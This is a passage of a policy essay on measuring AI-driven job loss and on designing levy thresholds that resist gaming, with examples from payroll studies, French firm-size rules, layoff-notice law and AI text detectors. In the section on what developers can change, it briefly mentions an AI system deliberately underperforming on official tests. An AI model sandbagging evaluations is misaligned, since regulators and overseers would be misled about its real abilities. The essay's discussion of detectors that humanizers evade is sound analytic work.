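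An immediate fall in hiring is hard to attribute to AI. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, calls the timing surprising because AI models could do little in 2022, and points out that the Federal Reserve had been raising interest rates since March of that year. Employers may have stopped hiring in anticipation of better AI, but nobody has shown this. Tucker estimates that interest-rate shocks could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline in young workers' employment, but not the sudden drop in hiring.

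Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates changed their estimate by only a tenth of a percentage point. Their measure of sensitivity comes mostly from industries that make goods, so it may be a poor guide to office work. The gap kept widening long after rates peaked, which is better evidence against the interest-rate explanation.

In *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Meng and Chen (2026) report the same kind of decline in government data, where young workers' employment in exposed industries has fallen by about 16 per cent relative to that of older workers and other industries. When they applied the same definition of exposure to the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009, they found relative falls of between 15 and 18 per cent, which generative AI cannot have caused. A law that charged AI companies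 whenever this measure fell by 10 per cent would therefore have applied the charge in both recessions.

Employment of older workers in exposed industries also fell in the earlier periods, whereas this time it seems to have risen slightly. That is some reason to think something new is happening. But Meng and Chen conclude that they cannot attribute the decline to AI from their data, and in a national household survey the relative fall is 12 per cent by one method and an imprecisely estimated 2 per cent by another.

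The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* casts doubt on AI as the cause, on the grounds that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are less likely to work in exposed jobs. This argument is weaker than it looks because Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the same gap between more and less exposed occupations among jobs that do not require a degree, including many clerical ones.

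### Why Denmark looks different

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, could observe who uses AI, which the American payroll studies cannot. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 highly exposed occupations, such as journalism, marketing and software development, at 7,000 Danish workplaces, and linked the answers to government records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they could rule out an average effect on users' earnings or hours larger than 2 per cent. They also found no effect on the earnings of people who used chatbots every day or said they saved more than an hour a day.

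A simple comparison of the records can be very misleading. Workers who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9 per cent more than similar workers who did not use them, but they were already earning more before chatbots existed.

Employment weakened among young Danes in exposed occupations, much as it did among young Americans. But workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots did not reduce young people's employment more than other workplaces did. Danish employers can hire and dismiss people about as easily as American ones, so rigid labour law does not explain the result.

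Several explanations could reconcile the Danish findings with the American figures. Firms that had not adopted AI may have hired less because they expected to adopt it, which would hide the effect when adopters are compared with non-adopters. Humlum and Vestergaard accept that anticipation would push their estimates towards zero. A cause unrelated to AI, such as higher interest rates, could have reduced hiring in both countries. The Danish data also stop in December 2024, and both AI and the American gap have grown a great deal since then. Finally, the Danish survey covers employees, so it provides little information about freelancers, for whom the evidence of substitution is strongest.

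Studies of other firms are inconclusive. Meng and Chen summarise American research finding slower junior hiring at firms that adopt AI, and other research linking the coding assistant Copilot to more hiring of entry-level software engineers. Swedish law favours longer-serving staff in layoffs, which gives employers a reason to cut young workers whatever caused the layoffs. Larger job losses among young workers in Sweden are therefore poor evidence, on their own, that AI replaced anyone.

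### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, economists at Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI in their announcements between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. The Bureau of Labor Statistics usually counts between 1.5 and 2 million layoffs and discharges a month across the US economy, or 63 to 84 million over the same period. The layoffs attributed to AI are roughly 0.3 per cent of that total.

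AI's share of layoffs depends on the total used for comparison. In May 2026 employers cited AI for 38,579 planned cuts, about 40 per cent of the cuts that the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded that month. The same cuts would be only 2 or 3 per cent of all layoffs and discharges in a typical month, because most employers never announce theirs. A statute that applied when AI accounted for a tenth of layoffs would need to specify which total applies.

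By October the number of cuts attributed to AI had fallen about thirtyfold, to 1,265. AI was becoming more capable in this period, and its pass rate on freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index more than doubled between July and November. A few large announcements can dominate a month's total, and companies may also have changed the reasons they give for cuts. A company that hired too many people has a reason to tell investors that AI has made it more efficient. A tax or legal duty on cuts attributed to AI would instead give companies a reason not to mention AI, as with New York's checkbox.

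Some companies may be truthful in giving AI as the reason for layoffs even when it has replaced none of the workers. Andy Challenger, whose firm compiles the monthly count of layoffs, argues that money for the lost jobs is going to AI whether or not AI is doing the work. Suppose a software company dismisses 100 people to help pay for an AI data centre. AI is the reason for the layoffs, but the work may go undone. Legislators writing a law to compensate people replaced by AI would have to decide whether to include these workers.

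Like layoff notices, the count misses hiring freezes and lost freelance work. Using its own model, Goldman estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June 2026, more than twice the average number of announced layoffs. The bank finds employment weakest in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Goldman's August analysis concluded that the effects were still limited to a narrow group of industries and workers.

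Goldman also estimates that employment in construction linked to data centres is 319,000 above trend. Here AI complements human work, though the jobs end when the buildings are finished. If a legislature used a net jobs figure as its trigger, electricians hired in Louisiana would offset graphic designers who had lost work in New York.

*Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Goldman's findings that, among people who lose jobs to AI, those aged 35 and over fare worst, and that finding another job takes about five weeks longer. The payroll studies find the harm among people under 26 because they look at who fails to get hired. A fund would therefore mostly help older workers if it used only layoff data, and younger workers if it used only employment gaps.

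### Attribution and delay

The table judges each kind of evidence by the six standards for a trigger.

| | Freelance job posts | Ramp's spending records | US payroll and government records | Danish linked surveys | Layoff announcements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measures the right thing | Work offered, but not pay | Substitution within firms | Employees' jobs, not freelancers' | Pay and hours of AI users | Planned cuts only |
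| Repeat measurements agree | On direction, less on size | From 3 to 30 cents per dollar | Depends on the dataset | Null results across 11 occupations | Swings widely by month |
| Timely | Immediate for the platform, a year or more for studies | Fast for Ramp | About two months for ADP, longer for government data | 15 months | Monthly |
| Attributes the effect to AI | Fairly well | Partly | Poorly | Best, but may miss market-wide effects | Poorly |
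| Affordable | Cheap for the platform | Cheap for Ramp | Cheap once records exist | Costly without registers like Denmark's | Cheap |
| Hard to manipulate | Platforms control the data | Firms could relabel purchases | Hard for one employer | Answers might change if money depended on them | Easy |

The most up-to-date sources are generally the worst for identifying causes. Layoff announcements come out every month but rely on the reasons employers give. The Danish study, which comes closest to isolating the effect of using AI, appeared in March 2026 but used data only through December 2024.

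Research can be correct but arrive too late for a law to serve its purpose. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu circulated their draft in February 2024, about 15 months after ChatGPT's release. By then, a freelancer might have gone a year with too little work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues first reported the gap for young workers in August 2025 and still do not present it as proof that AI is the cause. Someone who was 23 when ChatGPT came out is now too old to be in the group they study.

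With better records, researchers could get answers sooner. ADP removes firms' names from the data it shares, so researchers cannot check whether the firms that cut young workers were the ones using AI. Meng and Chen want employers' decisions about recruiting, replacing and dismissing people to be linked to records of AI use from before those decisions. Denmark came close to this because its statistics office could survey workers through their official digital mailboxes and match the answers to monthly pay records going back to 2008.

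## How thresholds can be gamed, and designs that resist it

Better records help only if people still keep them honestly when money depends on the result. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down when officials start using it for control. Goodhart's law is usually stated as the claim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more a government relies on a social statistic to make decisions, the more people will corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is meant to track. His example was school tests, which stop being a good guide to learning when teachers prepare pupils only for the test.

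Gaming means changing the measured number, or the facts it is based on, without changing what the number was meant to track. For example, a publisher is gaming a levy if it keeps generating its covers with AI but reports them as stock photographs. Going back to commissioning illustrators to avoid the levy is not gaming, because that is the effect the levy was intended to have.

### French firms with 49 employees

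French companies take on many legal duties when they reach 50 employees, including a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 per cent of payroll, a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing plan. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, found that the number of French manufacturing firms drops sharply between 49 and 50 employees. The United States has no such drop.

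Suppose each extra worker adds €2,000 a year to a firm's profit, and the duties that start at 50 workers cost €30,000 a year. Growing from 49 workers to 55 would add only €12,000 before the cost of the duties, so the firm stays at 49. It gains from crossing the threshold only if it can grow beyond 64 workers. Garicano and colleagues estimate that the duties cost larger firms the equivalent of a 2.3 per cent tax on labour, and that they reduce French GDP by 3.4 per cent, or by 1.3 per cent if wages could fall freely.

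But many of the firms at 49 may have more employees than they report. *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022) compares the headcounts that firms declared in their tax returns with headcounts rebuilt from payroll records. The declared figures show a large spike at 49 that does not appear in the payroll figures. The share of firms that under-reported their size jumped from about 50 per cent to 70 per cent at the threshold. Firms with 50 workers were much more likely to leave out one, firms with 51 to leave out two, and so on, which is hard to explain as careless counting.

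Firms risked little by under-reporting their headcount, because errors in the declared figure brought no tax penalty, whereas errors in payroll filings could bring heavy fines. Outsiders such as unions could usually see only the declared figure. When the declared headcount passed 49, the share of firms with a works council, or trying to elect one, rose from around 25 to 60 per cent.

The payroll evidence weakens the claim that the duties stunt French firms but does not settle it. Garicano and colleagues got similar estimates from payroll data, because their method relies mainly on the shortage of firms at every size above 50 and less on the spike itself. The finding about paperwork is more useful for designing an AI duty. If companies can choose the figure they report and nobody checks it against another record, many will probably choose one just below the threshold.

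### Layoffs below the notice threshold

US federal law requires notice of a layoff of 50 to 499 people at one site only if they make up at least 33 per cent of the site's workforce. At a site with 160 employees, an employer can dismiss 52 people without notice but not 53. To stop employers from splitting a layoff into smaller ones, the law adds together job losses within 90 days unless the employer shows that they had separate causes, as the State of Oregon's *Business Closing* explains. Thirty dismissals in January and thirty in March would normally count as sixty, but the two rounds would count separately if the second came in June.

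Some employers stagger their layoffs to avoid giving notice, according to the law firm Parker Poe's *WARN Act Does Not Prohibit Employers From Spacing Layoffs*, but it is unclear how common this is. The Cleveland Fed's *Advance Layoff Notice Provision and WARN Act* (2024) describes research by Addison and Blackburn, who listed staggering among several possible reasons for the WARN Act's weak effect but found no strong evidence for any of them. The Upjohn Institute's *Strategic Firm Behavior and Worker Outcomes under Advance Notice Regulations* reports preliminary evidence that firms in Canada, where larger layoffs require longer notice, adjust the size of their layoffs to avoid the longer periods.

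The US figures show how much a threshold can miss even without deliberate avoidance. GAO's *The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act* (2003), a report by Congress's audit office, examined 8,350 mass layoffs and plant closures in 2001. Only 1,974 of them, or 24 per cent, appeared to require notice. The one-third rule alone exempted 45 per cent of the mass layoffs, which affected about 415,000 workers. Employers gave notice in 717 of the 1,974 cases, or 36 per cent. An official who counted job losses from legally required notices would have seen fewer than one in eleven of these events.

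No federal agency enforces the federal layoff notice law, so workers have to sue. States can do modestly better by setting lower thresholds. *A Word of WARN-ing* (Malik and Rabier, 2025) found that state notice laws raised workers' chance of getting at least 30 days' notice by about 4 percentage points, with the largest effects where the laws covered smaller firms.

A bill in Congress, described in Law and the Workplace's *Congress Proposes Major Overhaul of WARN* (2026), would drop the percentage test and require notice when ten people at a site, or 250 across the company, lose their jobs within 90 days. Counting across sites would stop an employer from avoiding notice by spreading a large layoff over many offices. The ten-person threshold would cover many more layoffs, but an employer could still stay under it by laying off nine people at a site.

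### What developers can change

AI developers would have the most influence over a trigger based on a test of their systems. Suppose a system matches or beats professionals on 70 per cent of document tasks and 20 per cent of video and 3D tasks, and a legal duty applies once the overall score reaches 50 per cent. The system reaches that threshold only if documents make up at least 60 per cent of the test. A developer that helped to choose the tasks could reasonably argue that video deserves more weight.

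Budgets and settings matter almost as much. Extra checking and repeated attempts added 5 points to GPT-5's score. If they added as much to another system's score, its developer could file a 47 per cent result from the basic set-up and sell the 52 per cent version as a premium option.

Customers can also improve a system after the test, for example by fine-tuning it on one author's books. Fine-tuning is cheap, and it made AI much better at imitating the fifty authors. A developer could submit the standard model, score far below the threshold, and leave the fine-tuning to its customers.

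An AI system can also deliberately perform below its real ability, for example because its developer trained it to do badly on anything that resembles an official test.

### What employers and publishers can change

If a law exempts work that a person supervises, the cheapest response is to hire a supervisor in name only. A publisher that pays someone $40 an hour to approve twenty AI-generated covers an hour adds $2 to the cost of each, while commissioning a cover costs $1,000. McGurk and Khachaturov ask whether the person's judgement or accountability is part of what the customer is buying or only incidental. They propose this test for deciding when human work deserves a higher price, but a regulator could apply it here by looking at how long reviewers spend on each cover and how often they reject one. A reviewer who rejects one cover in 500 is probably incidental, but a publisher that knew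 about the check could tell its reviewers to reject one in ten and generate replacements for a few cents.

A company can split each job between a person and AI, which keeps its number of human commissions steady while it pays people much less. Suppose a publisher used to pay illustrators $1,000 a cover for 100 covers a year, and now pays them $50 a cover for a rough sketch that AI finishes. It still reports 100 commissions, but its spending on illustrators has fallen from $100,000 to $5,000. Measuring spending instead of commissions would reveal the drop.

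An employer may be able to relabel an AI layoff without lying. According to the National Law Review, the reasons on New York's layoff notices include economic circumstances, the end of a contract, bankruptcy, a sale and relocation. A call centre that loses a client and replaces the remaining staff with AI can truthfully cite the lost contract. Companies often cite AI in public. Giella reports that it was the stated reason for 21 per cent of the cuts announced nationally in the first eleven months of 2026.

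### Sellers and AI detectors

Sellers already have a reason to hide their use of AI, since buyers in art auctions paid less for pictures they believed were made with its help. A levy on AI books would give self-published authors another reason. Officials could use detection software to look for undeclared AI text, but the software's reliability depends heavily on how the seller produced the text.

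A detector's false positive rate is the share of human text it flags as AI, and its false negative rate is the share of AI text it misses (Jabarian and Imas, *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, 2025). Vendors' claims rarely reflect both rates under realistic conditions. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) lists advertised accuracies of 99.98 per cent for Pangram and 99.39 per cent for GPTZero, both from the companies' own tests.

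Epoch AI tested the AI text detectors Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai on AI text and on 495 human passages from before ChatGPT. The detectors came close to their advertised figures on text from a simple prompt but did much worse when the AI had samples of an author's writing to imitate, according to The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style*. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) tested detectors against "humanizers", programs that rewrite AI text to pass as human.

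| Text | Detectors' errors | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Human, before ChatGPT | Two commercial detectors flagged none; a third flagged 3.8% | Epoch AI, The Decoder |
| AI, simple prompt | Missed at most 0.7% | Epoch AI, The Decoder |
| AI, rewritten by a humanizer | Best detector missed 43%; four others missed 80–95% | *Humanized but Still True?*, at a 5% false positive rate |
| AI, fine-tuned on one author | Pangram missed 97% | Chakrabarty and colleagues' imitation experiment |

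A detector that flags 5 per cent of AI text and 5 per cent of human text is no better than chance, and the weakest of the four performed at that level on rewritten text. Free tools can also harm honest writers. BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a summary of Jabarian and Imas's study, reports that open-source detectors flagged up to 78 per cent of human text as AI-written.

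Detection is getting cheaper. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) found that one general-purpose language model costs $27 per 1,000 documents, compared with $376 for Pangram. It also found that such models almost never flag trustworthy human documents as AI-written, though they do so more often on newer text.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 new novels are AI-written, and officials use a detector that flags 57 per cent of AI novels and 5 per cent of human ones. It flags 114 AI novels and 40 human ones, so about a quarter of the authors it accuses are innocent. Officials who wanted only the overall share could correct for the errors:

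AI share = (share flagged − false positive rate) ÷ (share of AI text caught − false positive rate)

If 200 of 1,000 novels are written by AI, a detector that catches 57 per cent of AI novels and wrongly flags 5 per cent of human ones will flag 154 books, or 15.4 per cent. Officials can correct for these error rates by calculating (15.4 − 5) ÷ (57 − 5), which gives the true AI share of 20 per cent. But if sellers switch to a better humanizer, software that rewrites AI text to avoid detection, and the detector then catches only 20 per cent of AI novels, it will flag 80 books. Officials who still used the old detection rate would estimate the AI share at 5.8 per cent, and a levy that began at 10 per cent would lapse even though the true share was still 20 per cent.

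Officials also could not easily find out that the detection rate had fallen. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), a study of university applications, has the same problem. Its researchers could check false positives on essays from before ChatGPT, but the study gives no false negative rate because nobody knows which later applicants used AI.

Jabarian and Imas suggest that decision-makers set a cap on the error they care about most before comparing detectors. Only Pangram met a cap of 0.5 per cent on false positives without losing accuracy. A legislature could write such a cap into law instead of naming a product. Even then, a detector is better suited to choosing which books to investigate than to deciding who pays.

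### Claimants and index builders

People who would receive money have the opposite incentive, and they can act on it without falsifying any data. An illustrator who earned $40,000 in 2019, $60,000 in a boom year in 2021 and $35,000 in 2026 has lost $5,000 measured against 2019 or $25,000 measured against 2021. An authors' group could choose a detector setting that flags more text as AI. In the admissions study, GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers counted "mixed" results as AI and accepted less confident verdicts.

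The people who build an official index make similar choices, usually with no bad motive. In *Towards the Terminator Economy*, Colombo, Mercorio and colleagues (2024) asked three small language models to rate from 1 to 5 how well AI could do each task in the O*NET database. They used the most common rating, or the lowest when all three differed. A task rated 2, 3 and 5 would score 2, although its average rating is 3.3. Colombo and colleagues regard their rule as conservative, which is sensible in research, but if a law applied only to tasks scoring 3 or more, the rule would exempt this one.

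### A duty that starts at 50 per cent

Chance can move a score even when everyone is honest. Suppose a duty starts when a system's win-or-tie rate reaches 50 per cent on 200 tasks, and a particular system's true rate is 52 per cent. The standard error, which measures how much the score would typically vary from one set of tasks to another, is

√(0.52 × 0.48 ÷ 200) ≈ 3.5 percentage points

A system with a true rate of 52 per cent is 2 points, or 0.57 standard errors, above the 50 per cent threshold, so it scores below the threshold and avoids paying about 29 per cent of the time. Likewise, a system with a true rate of 48 per cent has to pay about 29 per cent of the time. The law's wording also matters, because a score of exactly 100 out of 200 is fairly likely. Calculated exactly, the first system's chance of avoiding payment is about 26 per cent if the law applies at "50 per cent or more"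 and 31 per cent if it applies at "more than 50 per cent".

If the developer can repeat the test on new tasks and submit whichever result it likes, the chance that at least one score falls below 50 per cent rises to about 64 per cent with three attempts and 81 per cent with five. A law should therefore make developers register each test before they run it and report every result.

How ties are counted matters more than chance does. Suppose the 52 per cent consists of 40 per cent wins and 12 per cent ties.

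| Treatment of ties | True score | Chance of escaping the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Count as successes | 52% | 29% |
| Count as half | 46% | 89% |
| Leave out of the total | 45.5% | 89% |
| Count as failures | 40% | More than 99% |

A developer could lower its score without changing the formula. If the judging form made judges choose a winner, and they split the former ties evenly, the score would fall to 46 per cent. A statute that relies on a win-or-tie rate would have to specify the judging form as well as the threshold.

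A larger test would reduce the role of luck. It would need about 1,700 tasks to cut the 52 per cent system's chance of escape to 5 per cent.

### Gradual rates

A sudden threshold can make a small change in score worth a lot of money. Suppose a company with €100 million in AI revenue owes nothing if its score is below 50 and 3 per cent of that revenue if its score is above 50. Moving its score from 52 to 49 saves it €3 million. If the rate instead rose steadily from zero at a score of 40 to 3 per cent at a score of 60, each point would be worth €150,000, and the same move would save €450,000. The company would owe €1.8 million at its true score of 52, and a typical sampling error of 3.5 points would change the bill by about €525,000 either way.

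However, gradual rates give more companies a reason to game the measure. A company at 58 per cent would have little hope of dropping below a sudden threshold at 50, but under the gradual rate every point it dropped would save it money. Disputes would be more common but over smaller sums. That is probably better overall, because a company is less likely to build a special version of its product, or risk a fine, to save €150,000 than to save €3 million. The AI tax bill in Congress uses a sliding rate for a similar reason, though it ties the rate to unemployment.

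Averaging over time is a weaker remedy. From 2001 to 2019, French duties generally began only after a firm had exceeded 50 employees for at least 12 months in the previous three years, and the firm then had another year to comply. But the spike at 49 in declared headcounts persisted throughout the years Askenazy and colleagues studied. A three-year average would also be far too slow for AI, because pass rates on the Remote Labor Index have risen so quickly.

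### Several indicators

A law could rely on more than one measure. Suppose that, under each measure, the duty correctly applies to the 52 per cent system 71 per cent of the time and wrongly applies to the 48 per cent system 29 per cent of the time, and that the measures' errors are independent.

| Rule | Duty applies to the 52% system | Duty applies to the 48% system |
|---|---|---|
| One indicator | 71% | 29% |
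| Both of two | 51% | 8% |
| Either of two | 92% | 49% |
| Two of three | 80% | 20% |

A rule that applies only when two indicators both cross their thresholds protects companies from being covered by mistake, but it lets a company escape by moving one number. If the rule instead requires any two of three indicators, a company that crosses all three thresholds would have to move two numbers to escape. The two-of-three rule also produces fewer false positives and false negatives than a single indicator.

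Using several indicators makes a threshold harder to game only if the indicators are of different kinds. Three blind tests that use the same developer-approved settings would all be wrong in the same way. A better set would combine a test of the system, publishers' spending on commissions and a survey of what buyers would have done without AI, since no single company controls all three. The French payroll records exposed the false headcounts only because employers had filed the records for a separate purpose and risked fines for errors.

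Adding indicators also delays the decision, because the two-of-three rule can't be met until two indicators have results. Blind tests take weeks and good employment studies take a year or more, so the choice of indicators would largely determine when anyone got paid.

### Hidden tasks and audits

Developers cannot tailor a system to tasks they have never seen. An independent body could set new tasks every year, keep them secret until the test is over, and buy access to each system as an ordinary customer so that the developer could not supply a special version. It should draw the tasks at random from recent real commissions, or lobbying would shift to the choice of tasks.

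This would be expensive. Suppose each task takes a professional seven hours to write and complete, as in OpenAI's test, three judges spend an hour each on the comparison, and everyone earns $60 an hour. Each task would then cost $600, so 200 tasks would cost $120,000 and 1,700 about $1 million, before computing and administration. The body could spread the cost of writing tasks over every system it tested that year, but it would have to pay for judging each system. AI judges would be cheaper, but the automated judge for the freelance projects passed two to three times as many as human evaluators did.

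At Pangram's list price, checking a 1,000-word preview for AI text costs 50 cents, and checking a 100,000-word novel costs $50. If officials checked only previews, an author could write the first chapter and generate the rest. Checking 1,000 words from a random place in each book would cost the same as checking a preview and be much harder to plan for.

Hidden tests cannot reveal how an employer uses AI, so officials would also need to audit employers' records. Audits deter cheating only if the expected penalty exceeds the gain. Suppose a publisher saves €500,000 by mislabelling its covers, and auditors check one publisher in twenty each year and always detect any mislabelling. A publisher caught cheating must repay the €500,000 and pay a fine. Cheating is profitable on average unless the fine exceeds €9.5 million. A fine that large could bankrupt a small publisher, and a court might refuse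 to impose it. If auditors check one in four, the fine only needs to exceed €1.5 million. More frequent audits cost more public money but allow smaller fines, which courts are more likely to impose.

### Presumptions and review dates

A US rule presumes that two small layoffs within 90 days were really one unless the employer shows otherwise. A legislature could similarly presume that AI replaced human work if a publisher buys an image generator and its spending on commissions falls by more than 30 per cent within a year. Suppose spending falls from $100,000 to $40,000. The publisher could rebut part of the presumption by showing that it had cancelled thirty books whose covers would have cost $30,000. The law would still presume that AI replaced the other $30,000 of work.

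This puts the burden on the party with the records, and gives it a reason to keep good ones. It also means that some companies will pay for losses AI did not cause because they cannot prove that it didn't. Small publishers would suffer most. One that commissions five covers in one year and three in the next has cut its commissions by 40 per cent, perhaps only because two authors missed their deadlines. Exempting publishers below a certain size would protect them but create another threshold for firms to stay under. If the presumption starts when a publisher buys AI, a publisher could avoid it by paying an outside studio to generate the covers, so the presumption would also have to cover bought-in work.

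Any fixed threshold will also become out of date as AI improves. A law could require an independent body to review the measure every year and recommend changes. California's new layoff law has a modest version of this. Giella reports that it requires the state to publish quarterly summaries of job losses to technology and to study AI's effect on hiring. But frequent reviews also give companies and claimants more chances to lobby for a definition that suits them. Running the old and new measures side by side for a year would show how much of any change in the score came from the new definition, though it would mean paying for both.

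### A flat levy instead

One objection to these complex designs is that no threshold is needed. A legislature could charge every AI company the same small percentage of revenue, or tax the electricity its data centres use. Nobody would have to prove that AI had replaced anyone, and no developer would gain by scoring 49 instead of 50. Either charge would be cheap, predictable and quick. Spending $1 million a year on measurement is hard to justify if a company would owe €3 million under a substitution test.

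Companies would still game a threshold based on AI revenue, but they would do it through their accounts. A company that sells office software with AI included for $30 a month could attribute only $2 of the price to AI, and one with a foreign subsidiary could shift revenue abroad. Tax authorities already deal with such disputes, and checking an invoice is easier than establishing what a publisher would have done without AI.

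The strongest objection to a flat levy is that it also charges uses that replace nobody. It would apply equally to a generator that produces cover art and to a program that describes photographs to blind people. If companies passed the levy on to customers, illustrators who use a chatbot to draft invoices would help pay for the harm that AI does to illustrators.

How much this matters depends on the rate. Someone who spends $240 a year on a chatbot would pay an extra $2.40 under a 1 per cent levy, which is less than the cost of establishing whether her use replaced human work. Under a 30 per cent levy she would pay an extra $72, which might put her off a use that harms nobody. A flat levy is therefore much easier to defend as a small contribution from the whole industry than as full compensation for lost work. European courts have been wary of indiscriminate charges even for private copying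 levies, which generally cost buyers little.

A flat levy also leaves open who should receive the money. Dividing it between illustrators, translators and call-centre workers would take some evidence of how much each group had lost, so the dispute about substitution would move from the companies paying the levy to the people claiming the money. An error in that evidence would be less serious, because it would change someone's share of the fund but not whether a company had to pay.

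A legislature could combine the two approaches by setting a low flat rate and letting a company pay less if it shows, on hidden tasks and at its own expense, that its product rarely replaces human work. Companies with such products would then have a reason to disclose evidence they would otherwise keep to themselves, and the rest would pay the full rate. The discount would also have to change gradually with the score, or developers would aim to score just below the cutoff. It would favour large companies, since a start-up with €2 million in revenue would save at most €20,000 under a 1 per cent levy, too little to justify a $120,000 test.
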